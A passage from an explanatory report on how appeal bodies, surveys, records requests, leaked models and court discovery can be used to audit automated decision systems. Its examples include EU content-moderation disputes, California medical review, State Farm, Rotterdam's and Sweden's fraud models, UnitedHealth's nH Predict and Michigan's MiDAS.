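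4. If the platform sends nothing, the centre may enter a default decision in the user's favour. When the dispute is about a post that is still online, reviewers can use the user's link instead.

The reviewers found that the photo broke no rule and recommended restoring it for adults only. Meta did so in March 2026. The centre takes 65 days on average to decide a dispute.

The photographer paid nothing. According to Cullen International's *Digital Services Act certification process for out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024), a body can charge users a nominal fee, which the platform refunds if they win. The platform must pay the body a reasonable fee that doesn't exceed its costs. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that in practice all eleven certified bodies are free to users, and the platform pays whether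 it wins or loses.

### How often platforms comply

Meta could have refused to restore the photo. Platforms must engage with dispute bodies in good faith, but the decisions don't bind them.

The most detailed compliance figures come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, summarises its results for 2025. Eder and Russo both work at User Rights. In 64.9% of cases, the platform ended up treating the content as User Rights thought it should. The figure was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. This measure is generous because it includes cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time with TikTok, 53% with LinkedIn and less than 7% with Meta.

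Appeals Centre Europe has less information because platforms don't consistently report what they did with its decisions. It sent them more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three civil society groups and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

An appeal body's verdict can be good audit evidence even if the platform ignores it. But a platform that can ignore verdicts also risks little by withholding evidence from the appeal body, and that withholding has damaged the data more than anything else.

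### Reviewed decisions and defaults

Between October 2025 and September 2026 the centre received 43,000 disputes, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). When reviewers saw the content, they overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time. The rate was 59% in the year to March 2026, which overlaps with the later period by six months. The figures for that earlier year show what an overall rate can conceal:

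| Type of dispute | Decided after review | Overturned after review | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Platform suspended the user's account | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Platform left up content the user had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% | 7,378 |

Only removals and suspensions can be false denials. About three quarters of the reviewed decisions were disputes over content a platform had left up, where an error is a false approval. The overturn rate for removals and suspensions together was just under half.

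The overall rate also depends on who complains about what. The same three civil society groups, which campaign against hate speech, brought nearly half of the reviewed disputes about content left up and won 68% of them. The rise to 74% may partly reflect a different mix of cases. By March 2026, reviewers had decided only 45 disputes about suspected scams left online. The latest report covered more than 1,000, and reviewers found that the content broke the platform's rules in 86% of them, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*.

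A default means that nobody compared the post with the rules. Counting defaults as errors would raise the overturn rate for the year to March from 59% to 88%, but defaults should be treated as missing data when estimating an error rate. The share of wrong removals among those the centre decided could be anywhere from about 17%, if every defaulted removal was correct, to about 84%, if every one was mistaken. For suspensions, the range is about 1% to 98%. These ranges cover only users who brought a dispute.

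Defaults do measure whether a platform can produce the evidence for its own decisions. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the year to September.

A platform can have legitimate reasons for sending nothing. Platforms told dispute bodies that some suspensions punished behaviour rather than content, which would put those suspensions outside Article 21. The ODS Network accepts this argument for hacking attempts or the spread of malware, but rejects it when a user has lost an account after several strikes, since each strike was for a particular post. A dispute body should therefore record separately whether the platform couldn't find the content, refused to send it on legal grounds or didn't reply.

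Because the platform controls the evidence, it could also skew which cases get reviewed. Suppose users dispute 1,000 removals, of which 500 were wrong. If the platform sends evidence for 300 correct removals and only 100 wrong ones, reviewers will overturn 25% of the cases they see. None of these sources shows a platform doing this deliberately, but an auditor can't rule it out when the platform withholds most of the files.

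User Rights has the same problem. It found against platforms in 84.4% of all concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed on their legal substance. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

User Rights also records a third outcome, in which the platform reverses its decision early in the proceedings. This happened in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was above half at one platform and around 2% at another. An early reversal may be an admission of error or an easy way to end the dispute, so an audit should count it separately.

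### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up the Oversight Board to give final rulings on content on its platforms. It pays for the Board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust stops Meta from cutting a member's pay after an unwelcome ruling, but the Board's long-term future still depends on Meta adding money. The same trust gave Appeals Centre Europe its start-up grant, and about four fifths of the centre's eligible disputes in the year to March concerned Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

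The Oversight Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. Its broader policy recommendations aren't binding, and neither are a dispute body's decisions. Users can appeal to the Board after going through Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. A committee of Board members picks the few that raise difficult questions or could affect many other users.

By the end of 2021, Meta's Oversight Board had received more than a million appeals and issued 20 rulings, 14 of them against Meta. That 70% can't be used as an error rate, because the Board's selection committee chose the cases for their difficulty and importance. The committee could have found 20 such cases whether Meta had wrongly decided 1% of the appeals or half of them. If it chose easier cases, the overturn rate could change even if Meta's moderation didn't. Taking more cases wouldn't help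 unless the committee picked some of them at random.

One figure from the Board's early work is more useful to an auditor. When the Board shortlisted 130 cases, Meta reviewed them again and conceded that 51 of its original decisions had been wrong. The shortlist wasn't random either, but the result shows that a second review can expose many mistakes that the platform doesn't defend.

The Board can also improve a system without measuring its errors. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* describes more specific notices to users when Meta removes their content after a government report. Over a year, Meta's user notification rate rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

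### Independent medical review in California

California has offered independent medical review since 2001. A patient can use it when a health plan refuses treatment as medically unnecessary or experimental, or refuses to pay for emergency care. The patient usually has to complain to the plan first and wait up to 30 days, although urgent cases move faster.

The Department of Managed Health Care, the state regulator for most health plans, contracts with an outside review organisation, which assigns doctors who have no ties to the plan. Neither the plan nor the patient chooses them. The plans pay for the reviews, which are free for patients. The plan must hand over the medical records and follow the decision. The regulator can therefore get a decision on the merits in cases where an Article 21 body might have to issue a default decision.

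In recent years about seven in ten people who applied for a review got the treatment they wanted. That figure includes cases in which the plan reversed its denial before a doctor ruled, so it is higher than the share that reviewers overturned. An auditor should ask for the plan's reversals and the reviewers' reversals separately, as with the early reversals at User Rights.

The programme handles only a few thousand cases a year, while the department regulates plans covering about 30 million people. The success rate is therefore based on a small group, most of whom had already been through the plan's own complaint process.

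The programme publishes better data than most. Its public file lists the diagnosis, treatment, type of refusal and verdict for each reviewed case, along with a summary of the doctor's findings and the patient's sex and age band. A researcher can use it to find treatments that plans repeatedly refuse and reviewers repeatedly approve. The file omits the name of the plan in each case, although the department publishes totals by plan elsewhere. It also omits refusals that nobody appealed, so it can't show whether a plan wrongly refuses women more often than men.

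### When the appeal body gains from more appeals

When the deployer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. Article 21 gives dispute bodies the opposite incentive, because the user chooses the body and the platform pays for each dispute. A body that often rules for users may attract more of them and earn more fees.

The ODS Network says openly that its members depend on this income. It wants platforms to pay for defaults and for disputes in which the platform reverses its decision after the body has started work. Both requests are reasonable, since the body has done some work. But a default takes less work than a review, so a body that charged the same for both would earn more per hour when platforms didn't respond. The law's cap on fees should prevent this if the certifying regulator checks the cost of a default separately.

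Platforms benefit from fewer disputes, which may help explain why some make the dispute bodies hard to find. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, who criticise the fee system, write from a platform industry partnership, so their argument needs the same caution as the dispute bodies' own. But it rests on an experiment from 2018 and 2019, in which Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec had people play a game that imitated content moderation. They found that access to an outside dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. In the game, the complainant paid a significant fee and the dispute body's decision was binding. The platform refunded the fee and paid the dispute body only if the complaint succeeded.

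EU lawmakers made the appeal bodies' decisions non-binding and user fees optional, and competition between the bodies then drove the fees to zero. Hungary's body, the last to charge users, dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. The experiment therefore supports a different system from the EU's current one, with binding decisions and user fees.

Platforms now pay for every dispute, including the ones they win. If two platforms each face 1,000 disputes at an invented fee of €100, both pay €100,000, even if one wrongly decided 100 of the cases and the other 600. If platforms paid only for the disputes they lost, the first would pay €10,000 and the second €60,000, which would give the second a reason to fix its moderation.

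That arrangement could bias the dispute body instead. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026), which opened in September, announced that platforms would pay the costs when it decided against them. If it earns nothing when a platform wins, its budget depends on platforms losing. The Digital Services Act forbids linking the pay of a body's members to the outcome, but the organisation would still have a financial incentive to decide against platforms. A regulator could instead charge platforms for each lost dispute and pay every body a flat rate from a shared fund, much as a central pool paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

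Bringing back user fees would discourage weak complaints, but it would also deter people with little money. The cases would then be even less representative, and any bias against poorer users would be harder to detect.

None of this proves that dispute bodies favour users. An overturn rate of 59% or 72% could come from lenient reviewers, bad moderation or users who dispute only their strongest cases. A second body could check for leniency by deciding a random tenth of the first body's reviewed cases without seeing the original verdicts. California's programme needs this test less because patients can't choose a sympathetic reviewer.

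### What the record of each appeal should contain

Appeal bodies already collect some of the information that an auditor needs to look for bias:

| Body | Group information | Reasons | AI's part in the decision | Random unappealed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | User's country, but no published overturn rates by country | Platform, rule, and whether by default or review | Only in some case summaries | None |
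| Oversight Board | User's region | Rule and full written ruling | Only in some rulings | None |
| California's medical review | Sex and age band | Diagnosis, treatment, type of refusal and findings | None in the public file | None |

Many users won't want to give their ethnicity or religion to a body that is judging their post, so the body can ask on a separate, optional form that reviewers never see. It can also record the language of the post without asking the user. Appeals Centre Europe's results suggest that language would be worth studying. Its reviewers overturned 84% of the decisions disputed by a Slovak group and 64% of those disputed by a Polish group. The Slovak group's cases mostly involved hate speech in Slovak that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. Because the groups chose their own cases, the difference doesn't establish that moderation is worse in Slovak,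 but a random sample of posts in each language could show whether it is.

Reviewers should use a short list of reason codes to record why they disagreed. The codes might include applying the wrong rule, missing the context, overlooking evidence already in the file and receiving new evidence later. If reviewers gave only free-text explanations, somebody would have to read thousands of decisions to sort them by reason.

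Appeal records almost never show whether an AI system was involved, although platforms already hold that information. The Digital Services Act requires them to tell users whether they used automated means to restrict a post. The rules on automation may not be well enforced. In the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the European Commission how it enforces the duty to label automated decisions on reported content and the ban on fully automated complaint decisions. The ODS Network has drafted a list of what platforms should send with each case, down to the file format of a video, but it has no field for the AI system's involvement or the user's group. Platforms and dispute bodies are still negotiating the list, so these fields would be easy to add now.

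A useful record would include the model's version, its recommendation, its score and the threshold in force, and whether a person changed the result. An auditor could then compare overturn rates before and after a model update, or see whether staff correct the model's mistakes in one language more often than in another. Reviewers should not see this record until they have given their verdict.

The most valuable addition would be a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose a body draws 100 unappealed removals each month from the platform's complete list and mixes them in with its ordinary disputes. If 10% of removals are wrong, it will usually find between 4 and 16 errors a month. Finding 25 in a month would be a strong sign that something had changed. A year's 1,200 cases would give the error rate to within about 1.7 percentage points. If those cases were split equally between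 two languages, they would give the difference between the two error rates to within about 3.4 points.

The body should send the platform the same request for evidence in every case and leave out the user's complaint, so that the platform can't tell which cases are in the sample. If the platform still failed to supply ten of the 100 posts, the possible range for that month's error rate would widen by ten points, and the body should publish the range.

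Article 21 bodies can't start this alone, because they can act only on disputes that users bring. A platform would have to agree to it, or a regulator would need the power to order it. The European Commission is already discussing the system's faults with the largest platforms. Its *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas. California's regulator may find this easier to start, since it already has reviewers and a public file. It would need each plan's full list of refusals, and a way to offer treatment to patients found to have been wrongly refused it.

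## Audit without the deployer's cooperation

An appeal body can sample unappealed refusals only if the platform agrees or a regulator orders it. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and claimants' lawyers often have to work without either. They have five main methods, listed here from the least access to the most:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
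| Survey of affected people | Nothing from the deployer | Whether groups report different treatment | Can't show what caused the difference |
| Paired test applications | The ability to apply | Whether changing one trait changes the decision | Illegal for most insurance and benefit claims |
| Public-records request | Records that a public body holds | What an agency knew, agreed and tested | Doesn't reach private companies directly |
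| Leaked or released model | The model file and realistic cases to run | Which details raise or lower a score | Can't show which flags were wrong without outcome data |
| Court-ordered disclosure | A lawsuit that survives the early challenges | What the deployer's own documents contain | Slow, and limited to the legal claim |

A weak audit method can still lead to a stronger one. In several of the cases below, evidence that outsiders gathered on their own helped persuade a court or regulator to demand more evidence.

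### The State Farm survey

In June 2021, hail damaged the roof of Jacqueline Huskey's home in Matteson, Illinois. Her insurer, State Farm, took more than a month to respond to her claim and nearly four months to grant it, and then paid only for repairs inside the house, according to the *Class Action Complaint* (2022) that began Huskey v. State Farm. She estimates she spoke to the company 20 to 30 times. Huskey, who is Black, alleges that State Farm treats Black homeowners' claims with more suspicion than white homeowners' claims, in breach of the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against housing discrimination.

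One customer's experience can't establish a pattern. In 2021 the polling firm YouGov surveyed 648 white and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states:

| | White | Black | Gap and 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | 9 ± 8 points |
| Had to send extra documents | 46% | 64% | 18 ± 9 points |
| Needed three or more contacts with staff | 49% | 58% | 9 ± 9 points |

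The margins of error assume simple random samples. The paperwork gap is well outside its margin, but the other two gaps are about as large as their margins. For the third gap, the complaint relies on a 10% significance level instead of the usual 5%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 151 Black respondents. Interviewing more white customers, no matter how many, could reduce the margin of error on paperwork only from 8.6 points to 7.7. Splitting the same 799 interviews equally between the two groups would have reduced it to 6.8.

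Differences in the claims could also explain part of the gap. Suppose State Farm asks for extra documents in 40% of simple claims and 80% of complicated ones, whatever the customer's race. To produce the survey's figures, 15% of white customers' claims and 60% of Black customers' claims would have to be complicated. A difference that large seems unlikely, so complexity probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

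The results provide little evidence about false denials. YouGov asked how each claim ended, but the complaint lists significant gaps only in speed, paperwork and contacts with staff. Delay can still do damage, and Huskey says leaks ruined parts of her kitchen and two bathrooms while she waited. The complaint also suggests that some Black customers gave up. A future survey could better identify false denials by asking respondents for their decision letters and repair estimates and having independent adjusters review them.

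The survey also can't show that an algorithm caused the gap. The complaint alleges that the cause is software that separates suspicious or complicated claims from simple ones, but it alleges this only "on information and belief", the same phrase that introduces the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate.

### What the court has allowed in Huskey

In September 2023 Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed parts of the suit but let the central claim continue. She ruled that the homeowners "plausibly allege a connection between State Farm's policy and the statistical racial disparities", as Bloomberg Government's *State Farm Must Face Race Discrimination Suit Over Algorithms* (2023) reported. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling isn't a finding of bias. But a survey of 799 people had opened the way to discovery, when each side can demand the other's records.

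Progress since then has been slow. In February 2024 a magistrate judge limited the first phase of discovery to any tools State Farm uses to sort claims, according to court orders reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*. He noted that neither the homeowners nor the court knew whether such tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He postponed discovery of claims data for the whole class to a second phase.

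An auditor would do this in the opposite order, because claims data could show whether Black customers wait longer, whatever the cause. The judge chose his sequence for a practical reason: searching years of emails about a tool is a waste if the tool doesn't exist.

The homeowners also sent subpoenas to seven other companies, including the data firm Verisk, but the court suspended the subpoenas in April 2024 while it considered State Farm's objections. In January 2025 it granted State Farm a protective order and refused to compel further disclosure. Discovery was still under way in February 2026, more than three years after the suit began, and the court had not decided whether the case could proceed as a class action. State Farm has said the suit "does not reflect the values we hold", according to NPR Illinois (2022).

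### Paired test applications

In a paired test, the auditor submits two applications that differ only in the trait of interest, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. For one such test, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers nearly 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans got about 50% more replies than those with names common among Black Americans.

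Pairing removes the problem surveys have with comparing people whose claims differ. The auditor also knows the right answer because they wrote the applications. If both applications in a pair meet the rules, every refusal is a false denial.

Only pairs with different results provide evidence of bias. Suppose an auditor submits 200 valid pairs. The deployer approves both applications in 120 pairs and refuses both in 50. It approves only group A's application in 22 pairs and only group B's in 8. The false denial rate is 29% for group A and 36% for group B. If the trait made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time.

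The law severely limits testing with invented claims. Claiming insurance for a hailstorm that never happened is fraud, and making up a benefit claim is usually a crime too. Auditors can still test the steps before a claim, such as requesting a quote or advice on eligibility. They can also test a platform by posting the same harmless text in two languages and appealing any removal, although platforms often ban the fake accounts this requires. A deployer that recognises the test accounts can treat them better than real users.

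### EFF's request for bias tests

Records laws give outsiders a right to documents from public bodies. On 29 January 2026, EFF used the US Freedom of Information Act to ask CMS for records on WISeR, the Medicare pilot that pays private vendors for refusals. The request included "any tests for accuracy, bias, explainability, and hallucinations in participant technologies", according to EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026). CMS acknowledged the request in February but missed its legal deadlines, which gave it ten days to decide whether to speed up the request and 20 working days to answer it. EFF sued on 25 March.

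The suit has produced hundreds of pages of documents. EFF lists the vendors' contracts, applications from 66 companies, CMS's internal plan, its guide to auditing vendors, contractors' status reports, and providers' feedback on one vendor. The list doesn't include any test for accuracy, bias, or hallucinations.

That doesn't prove that nobody ran such tests. A vendor may have tested its software without giving CMS the results, or CMS may have withheld the tests or not reached them yet. An auditor should ask the agency to confirm in writing that it searched for tests and found none. That confirmation would establish that the agency was relying on software without holding any evidence about bias, which would be a useful finding in itself. The auditor should then check the applications and contracts for promises to test, which the auditor can follow up.

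### Outcome data from Sweden

When a deployer refuses to release records, another public body may hold copies. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a European investigative newsroom, asked Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency, in October 2021 about the algorithms it uses to choose people for fraud checks. Over three years the agency rejected nearly all of the newsroom's dozens of requests, and the reporters went to court twice. The agency once withheld figures as confidential even though it had already published them in its annual reports.

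The reporters then found a 2018 report in which ISF, the inspectorate that supervises the agency, criticised one of the models for unequal treatment. ISF gave them the data that the agency had refused to release. It covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 after they claimed temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. The model selected 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random.

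The random cases are the most valuable part, since they show how often each group makes mistakes whether or not the model suspects them. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet used them to estimate how often the model flagged people whose applications were correct:

| Group (comparison group) | Flagged by the model | Flagged despite a correct application | Flags that found a mistake |
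|---|---|---|---|
| Women (men) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign background (Swedish background) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree (degree) | 3.3 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median (above) | 3.0 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

Each figure is the group's rate divided by the comparison group's. Among parents with correct applications, the model was 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background. But investigators were also more likely to find a mistake when the model flagged someone from that group. The agency could use the last column to defend the model, and a critic could use the middle one to attack it, much as Northpointe and ProPublica did over COMPAS.

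The evidence about women is clearer, because all three measures point the same way. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, though a sample of this size could miss a small difference. If about a fifth of applications contained a mistake, the margin of error on the difference would be about five percentage points.

These figures measure needless investigations, not false denials. The data also doesn't show whether a mistake was deliberate, and nobody re-reviewed the investigators' conclusions. ISF supplied a separate table for each trait, so the reporters couldn't check whether women with a foreign background fared worst.

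The agency did not dispute the findings or the method. It replied that a wrongful flag isn't a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But an investigation can still delay payment. The agency had also designed its own fairness test for these flags, which suggests that it saw some risk in them.

That test was lenient. In its first step, a group fails only if its share of the flagged people is at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or differs from it by more than 30 percentage points. Men were 44% of the random sample, so the model could flag about three and a half times as many women as men, leaving men just above 22% of those flagged, and still pass. When the reporters applied the test to the 2017 data, only the results for higher education failed the first step. Those results passed the second step, so the model would have passed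 the agency's own procedure.

The investigation prompted Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, to begin examining the system in June 2025. IMY's *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) cites the reporters' article. The agency that ran the system stopped using the model that summer. It told Computer Weekly that it did so to assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that it now gets absence data from employers. In November IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case because the processing had ended, without ruling on whether it had been legal.

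### Running Rotterdam's fraud model

In Rotterdam, reporters had the model but no outcomes, the reverse of the Swedish case. Between 2017 and 2021 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of breaking the rules. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some had home visits, and small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

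Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city, among dozens, to hand over a working model. Lighthouse Reports also received the source code and a list of the model's 315 inputs. Citing privacy, the city refused to release the training data and sent summary charts instead, but the file also contained the individual records, without names. The city later confirmed that it had sent the records by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. The reporters kept them for the analysis and planned to delete them after publication.

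With the model and the records, the reporters could run paired tests without filing any false claims:

1. They made two copies of the records and changed one trait, so that everyone was a man in the first copy and a woman in the second.
2. They ran both copies through the model, which gave each person two scores.
3. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10% of scores in the original records.

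| Change to the records | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---|
| From man to woman | 1.25 |
| From having passed the Dutch language requirement to not having passed | Over 1.5 |
| From good to poor Dutch, across all the language variables | 2.2 |
| From single Dutch man to migrant mother | Over 5 |

Paired scoring separates the effect of a trait from the effects of other characteristics that tend to accompany it. In the real records, parents were 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. When the reporters changed every record to show one child, the share in the high-risk group was only 1.09 times the expected level. Most of the parents' overrepresentation therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to have.

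The results show how the model treated each trait, but not how many people it wrongly flagged, because the records didn't include the outcomes of investigations. Some altered records also described combinations of traits that rarely occur, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. The reporters repeated the tests on synthetic records and mostly got similar results.

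The city's own evaluation gives a rough idea of the model's errors. It found the model 50% better than random selection at finding rule-breaking, including honest mistakes. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule. If the same rate applied to the people the model ranked, about 32% of those it flagged would have broken one, so about two thirds of the investigations would have found nothing.

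Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said that its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021. The suspension came before the journalists obtained the model, and Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes it to criticism from government-backed auditors. The journalists added public evidence of how much each trait mattered.

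Simpler tools are easier to reconstruct. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet and script that more than 100 Dutch municipalities used over two decades to score benefit claimants. Once the reporters had a copy, they worked out its calculations. They also obtained runnable code for the French family benefits agency's model, again without data on outcomes. The agency, CNAF, confirmed to the reporters that it had never audited the model for bias.

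### The Lokken discovery order

Records laws don't let anyone request a private insurer's files, so outsiders usually need a court. The Lokken case against UnitedHealth shows what a court will order. The surviving contract claims are based on the plaintiffs' policy documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs say that nH Predict, an algorithm that projects the length of nursing home stays, made those decisions instead.

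In March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on seven groups of disputed requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, what it was for and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, plus the developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
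| Money | Projected savings on care after a hospital stay, and related records of the purchase of naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Pay, evaluation and disciplinary records of the care coordinators and medical directors who recommend such care, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | None of this request |
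| Investigations | Records of government investigations into AI in these decisions | Internal investigations into other algorithms and AI tools |
| Policies | Nursing home policies and training, from January 2017 | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth said it doesn't use nH Predict |

The staff records could show how naviHealth enforced its target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. The review board's files may show whether anyone inside the company asked how often the projections were wrong.

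The refusals follow from the legal claim, which is that software replaced doctors. The judge found the source code irrelevant because a court can decide that claim without reading it. An auditor would need a file that matches each patient's projection with the staff's decision to measure the tool's errors, but the order doesn't specifically require one. The surviving claims don't concern race, sex or disability, so the case may end without any evidence on bias.

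UnitedHealth must also identify the doctors and coordinators who decided to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. It had argued that naming everyone involved would mean listing thousands of people. If the 300 are a random sample, the plaintiffs could estimate, to within about six percentage points, how often staff followed the projection.

The judge cited the Senate subcommittee's 2024 report on denials as a reason to let the plaintiffs see documents from before UnitedHealth adopted nH Predict. Comparing decisions from before and after the adoption is one of the best ways to find out whether the tool changed them, and the plaintiffs could make a stronger case for seeing the earlier documents because investigators had already published the denial rates.

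### What has happened since March

The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days. On 4 May the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadlines for some of the records to 6 and 20 May (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). On 21 May it gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request approval of a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Fact discovery ends in March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began.

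The two sides have since argued over UnitedHealth's bids to CMS, which contain the calculations behind each plan's price. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' side. The plaintiffs asked for the bids in March to work out how much members had overpaid. An auditor would want the bids because they may show how much nursing care the company expected to pay for once it had the tool.

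UnitedHealth objected, and in May it announced a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs say that the company then refused to produce documents unless they consented to this defence. UnitedHealth filed an amended answer in September, so it appears to have received permission to change its defences.

Documents that a company hands over in a lawsuit don't automatically become public. In Huskey, both sides agreed to a confidentiality order in November 2023. Outsiders can often learn more from the motion to approve a class action, because lawyers often attach expert reports and internal documents to it. If a case settles before then, the public could see very little of this evidence.

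### Interests, small samples and fraud

People who run adversarial audits usually have a stake in the result. According to NYU Law, a law school centre and the law firm Fairmark worked with YouGov on the State Farm survey. The centre and Fairmark are now co-lead counsel for the homeowners, according to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *State Farm Algorithm Bias Lawsuit*. Amnesty International (2024) advised on the Swedish analysis and, on the day it came out, demanded that the agency stop using the system.

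Critics can also exaggerate. Feathers (2023) wrote in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that Rotterdam used its model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model ranked about that many, but the city investigated only about 1,000 a year, and not all of those people lost benefits.

The best reply is to let others check the work. Lighthouse Reports published its Swedish data and analysis, so the agency could have redone the calculations and pointed out any mistake. ISF, which had no stake in a news story, had also criticised the model years earlier. The equivalent check for the State Farm survey would be to compare it with the company's own claims data.

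A survey with 151 Black respondents is too small to measure State Farm's treatment of Black customers precisely, and it would be a poor basis for calculating damages. It can still justify a closer look, and State Farm could settle the question with records it already holds. Large datasets can also mislead, because an outsider who tests 315 inputs can publicise only the most dramatic results. It therefore matters that Lighthouse Reports published the results for all 315.

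Deployers also argue that disclosure helps fraudsters. Försäkringskassan's *Bidragsbrott* (2025) estimates that fraud in the benefit for parents of sick children costs about 800 million kronor a year, out of nearly 9 billion paid. The estimate is shaky, because the agency treated every application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud without establishing intent. Raising the threshold to four days would reduce the share of faulty applications counted as fraud from nearly a quarter to just over 6%.

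But the concern is reasonable even if the true figure is much lower. Someone with a copy of a live model could try different answers until the score fell.

The risk of helping fraudsters depends on what the agency releases. Publishing the share of women and men whom a model wrongly flags gives a fraudster nothing to exploit, and ISF had already published such results. Releasing a retired model is also fairly safe if its replacement works differently, and Rotterdam released its model only after suspending it. A court or regulator can let an independent auditor examine a live model's file under a confidentiality order and publish only the error rates.

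## Turn a finding into a correction

The city of Rotterdam and Sweden's social insurance agency both stopped using their models after outside criticism. Switching off a model protects future claimants but returns nothing to the people it has already harmed. A full correction also requires the deployer to find those people, pay them, and change whatever made the errors profitable. Most of the cases below became public through scandals or lawsuits, so they can't show how often deployers quietly fix faults themselves.

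### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to accuse claimants of fraud and charge them penalties, often without any person checking. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. The state's auditor, who had looked for false approvals, had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years. The agency responded with MiDAS, which falsely accused claimants of fraud.

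The system also searched claims dating back to 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. When lawyers challenged the accusations, the agency could not produce evidence for them. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, but that inadequate notices had stopped many people from appealing in time.

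By August 2015 the agency had stopped issuing fraud findings that no person had checked. Boing Boing (2016), quoting a Guardian report, notes that it introduced staff checks in the run-up to a scathing report by the state auditor. A first review of past findings then turned up a 93% error rate, and a member of Congress, Sander Levin, called for a full one. The agency re-reviewed the cases of people who had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The state's small business association, SBAM, published the breakdown:

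| Who made the finding | Findings re-reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Auditors seldom learn what happened to people who never appealed. Here, those people had somewhat weaker cases than those who did, but the agency had still wrongly accused them nearly 44,000 times. A remedy limited to successful appeals would have left all of those findings in place. The investigators' 44% error rate is also a reason not to rely on human checks, although investigators may have received the harder cases. The agency was reviewing its own work, so the true error rates could be higher.

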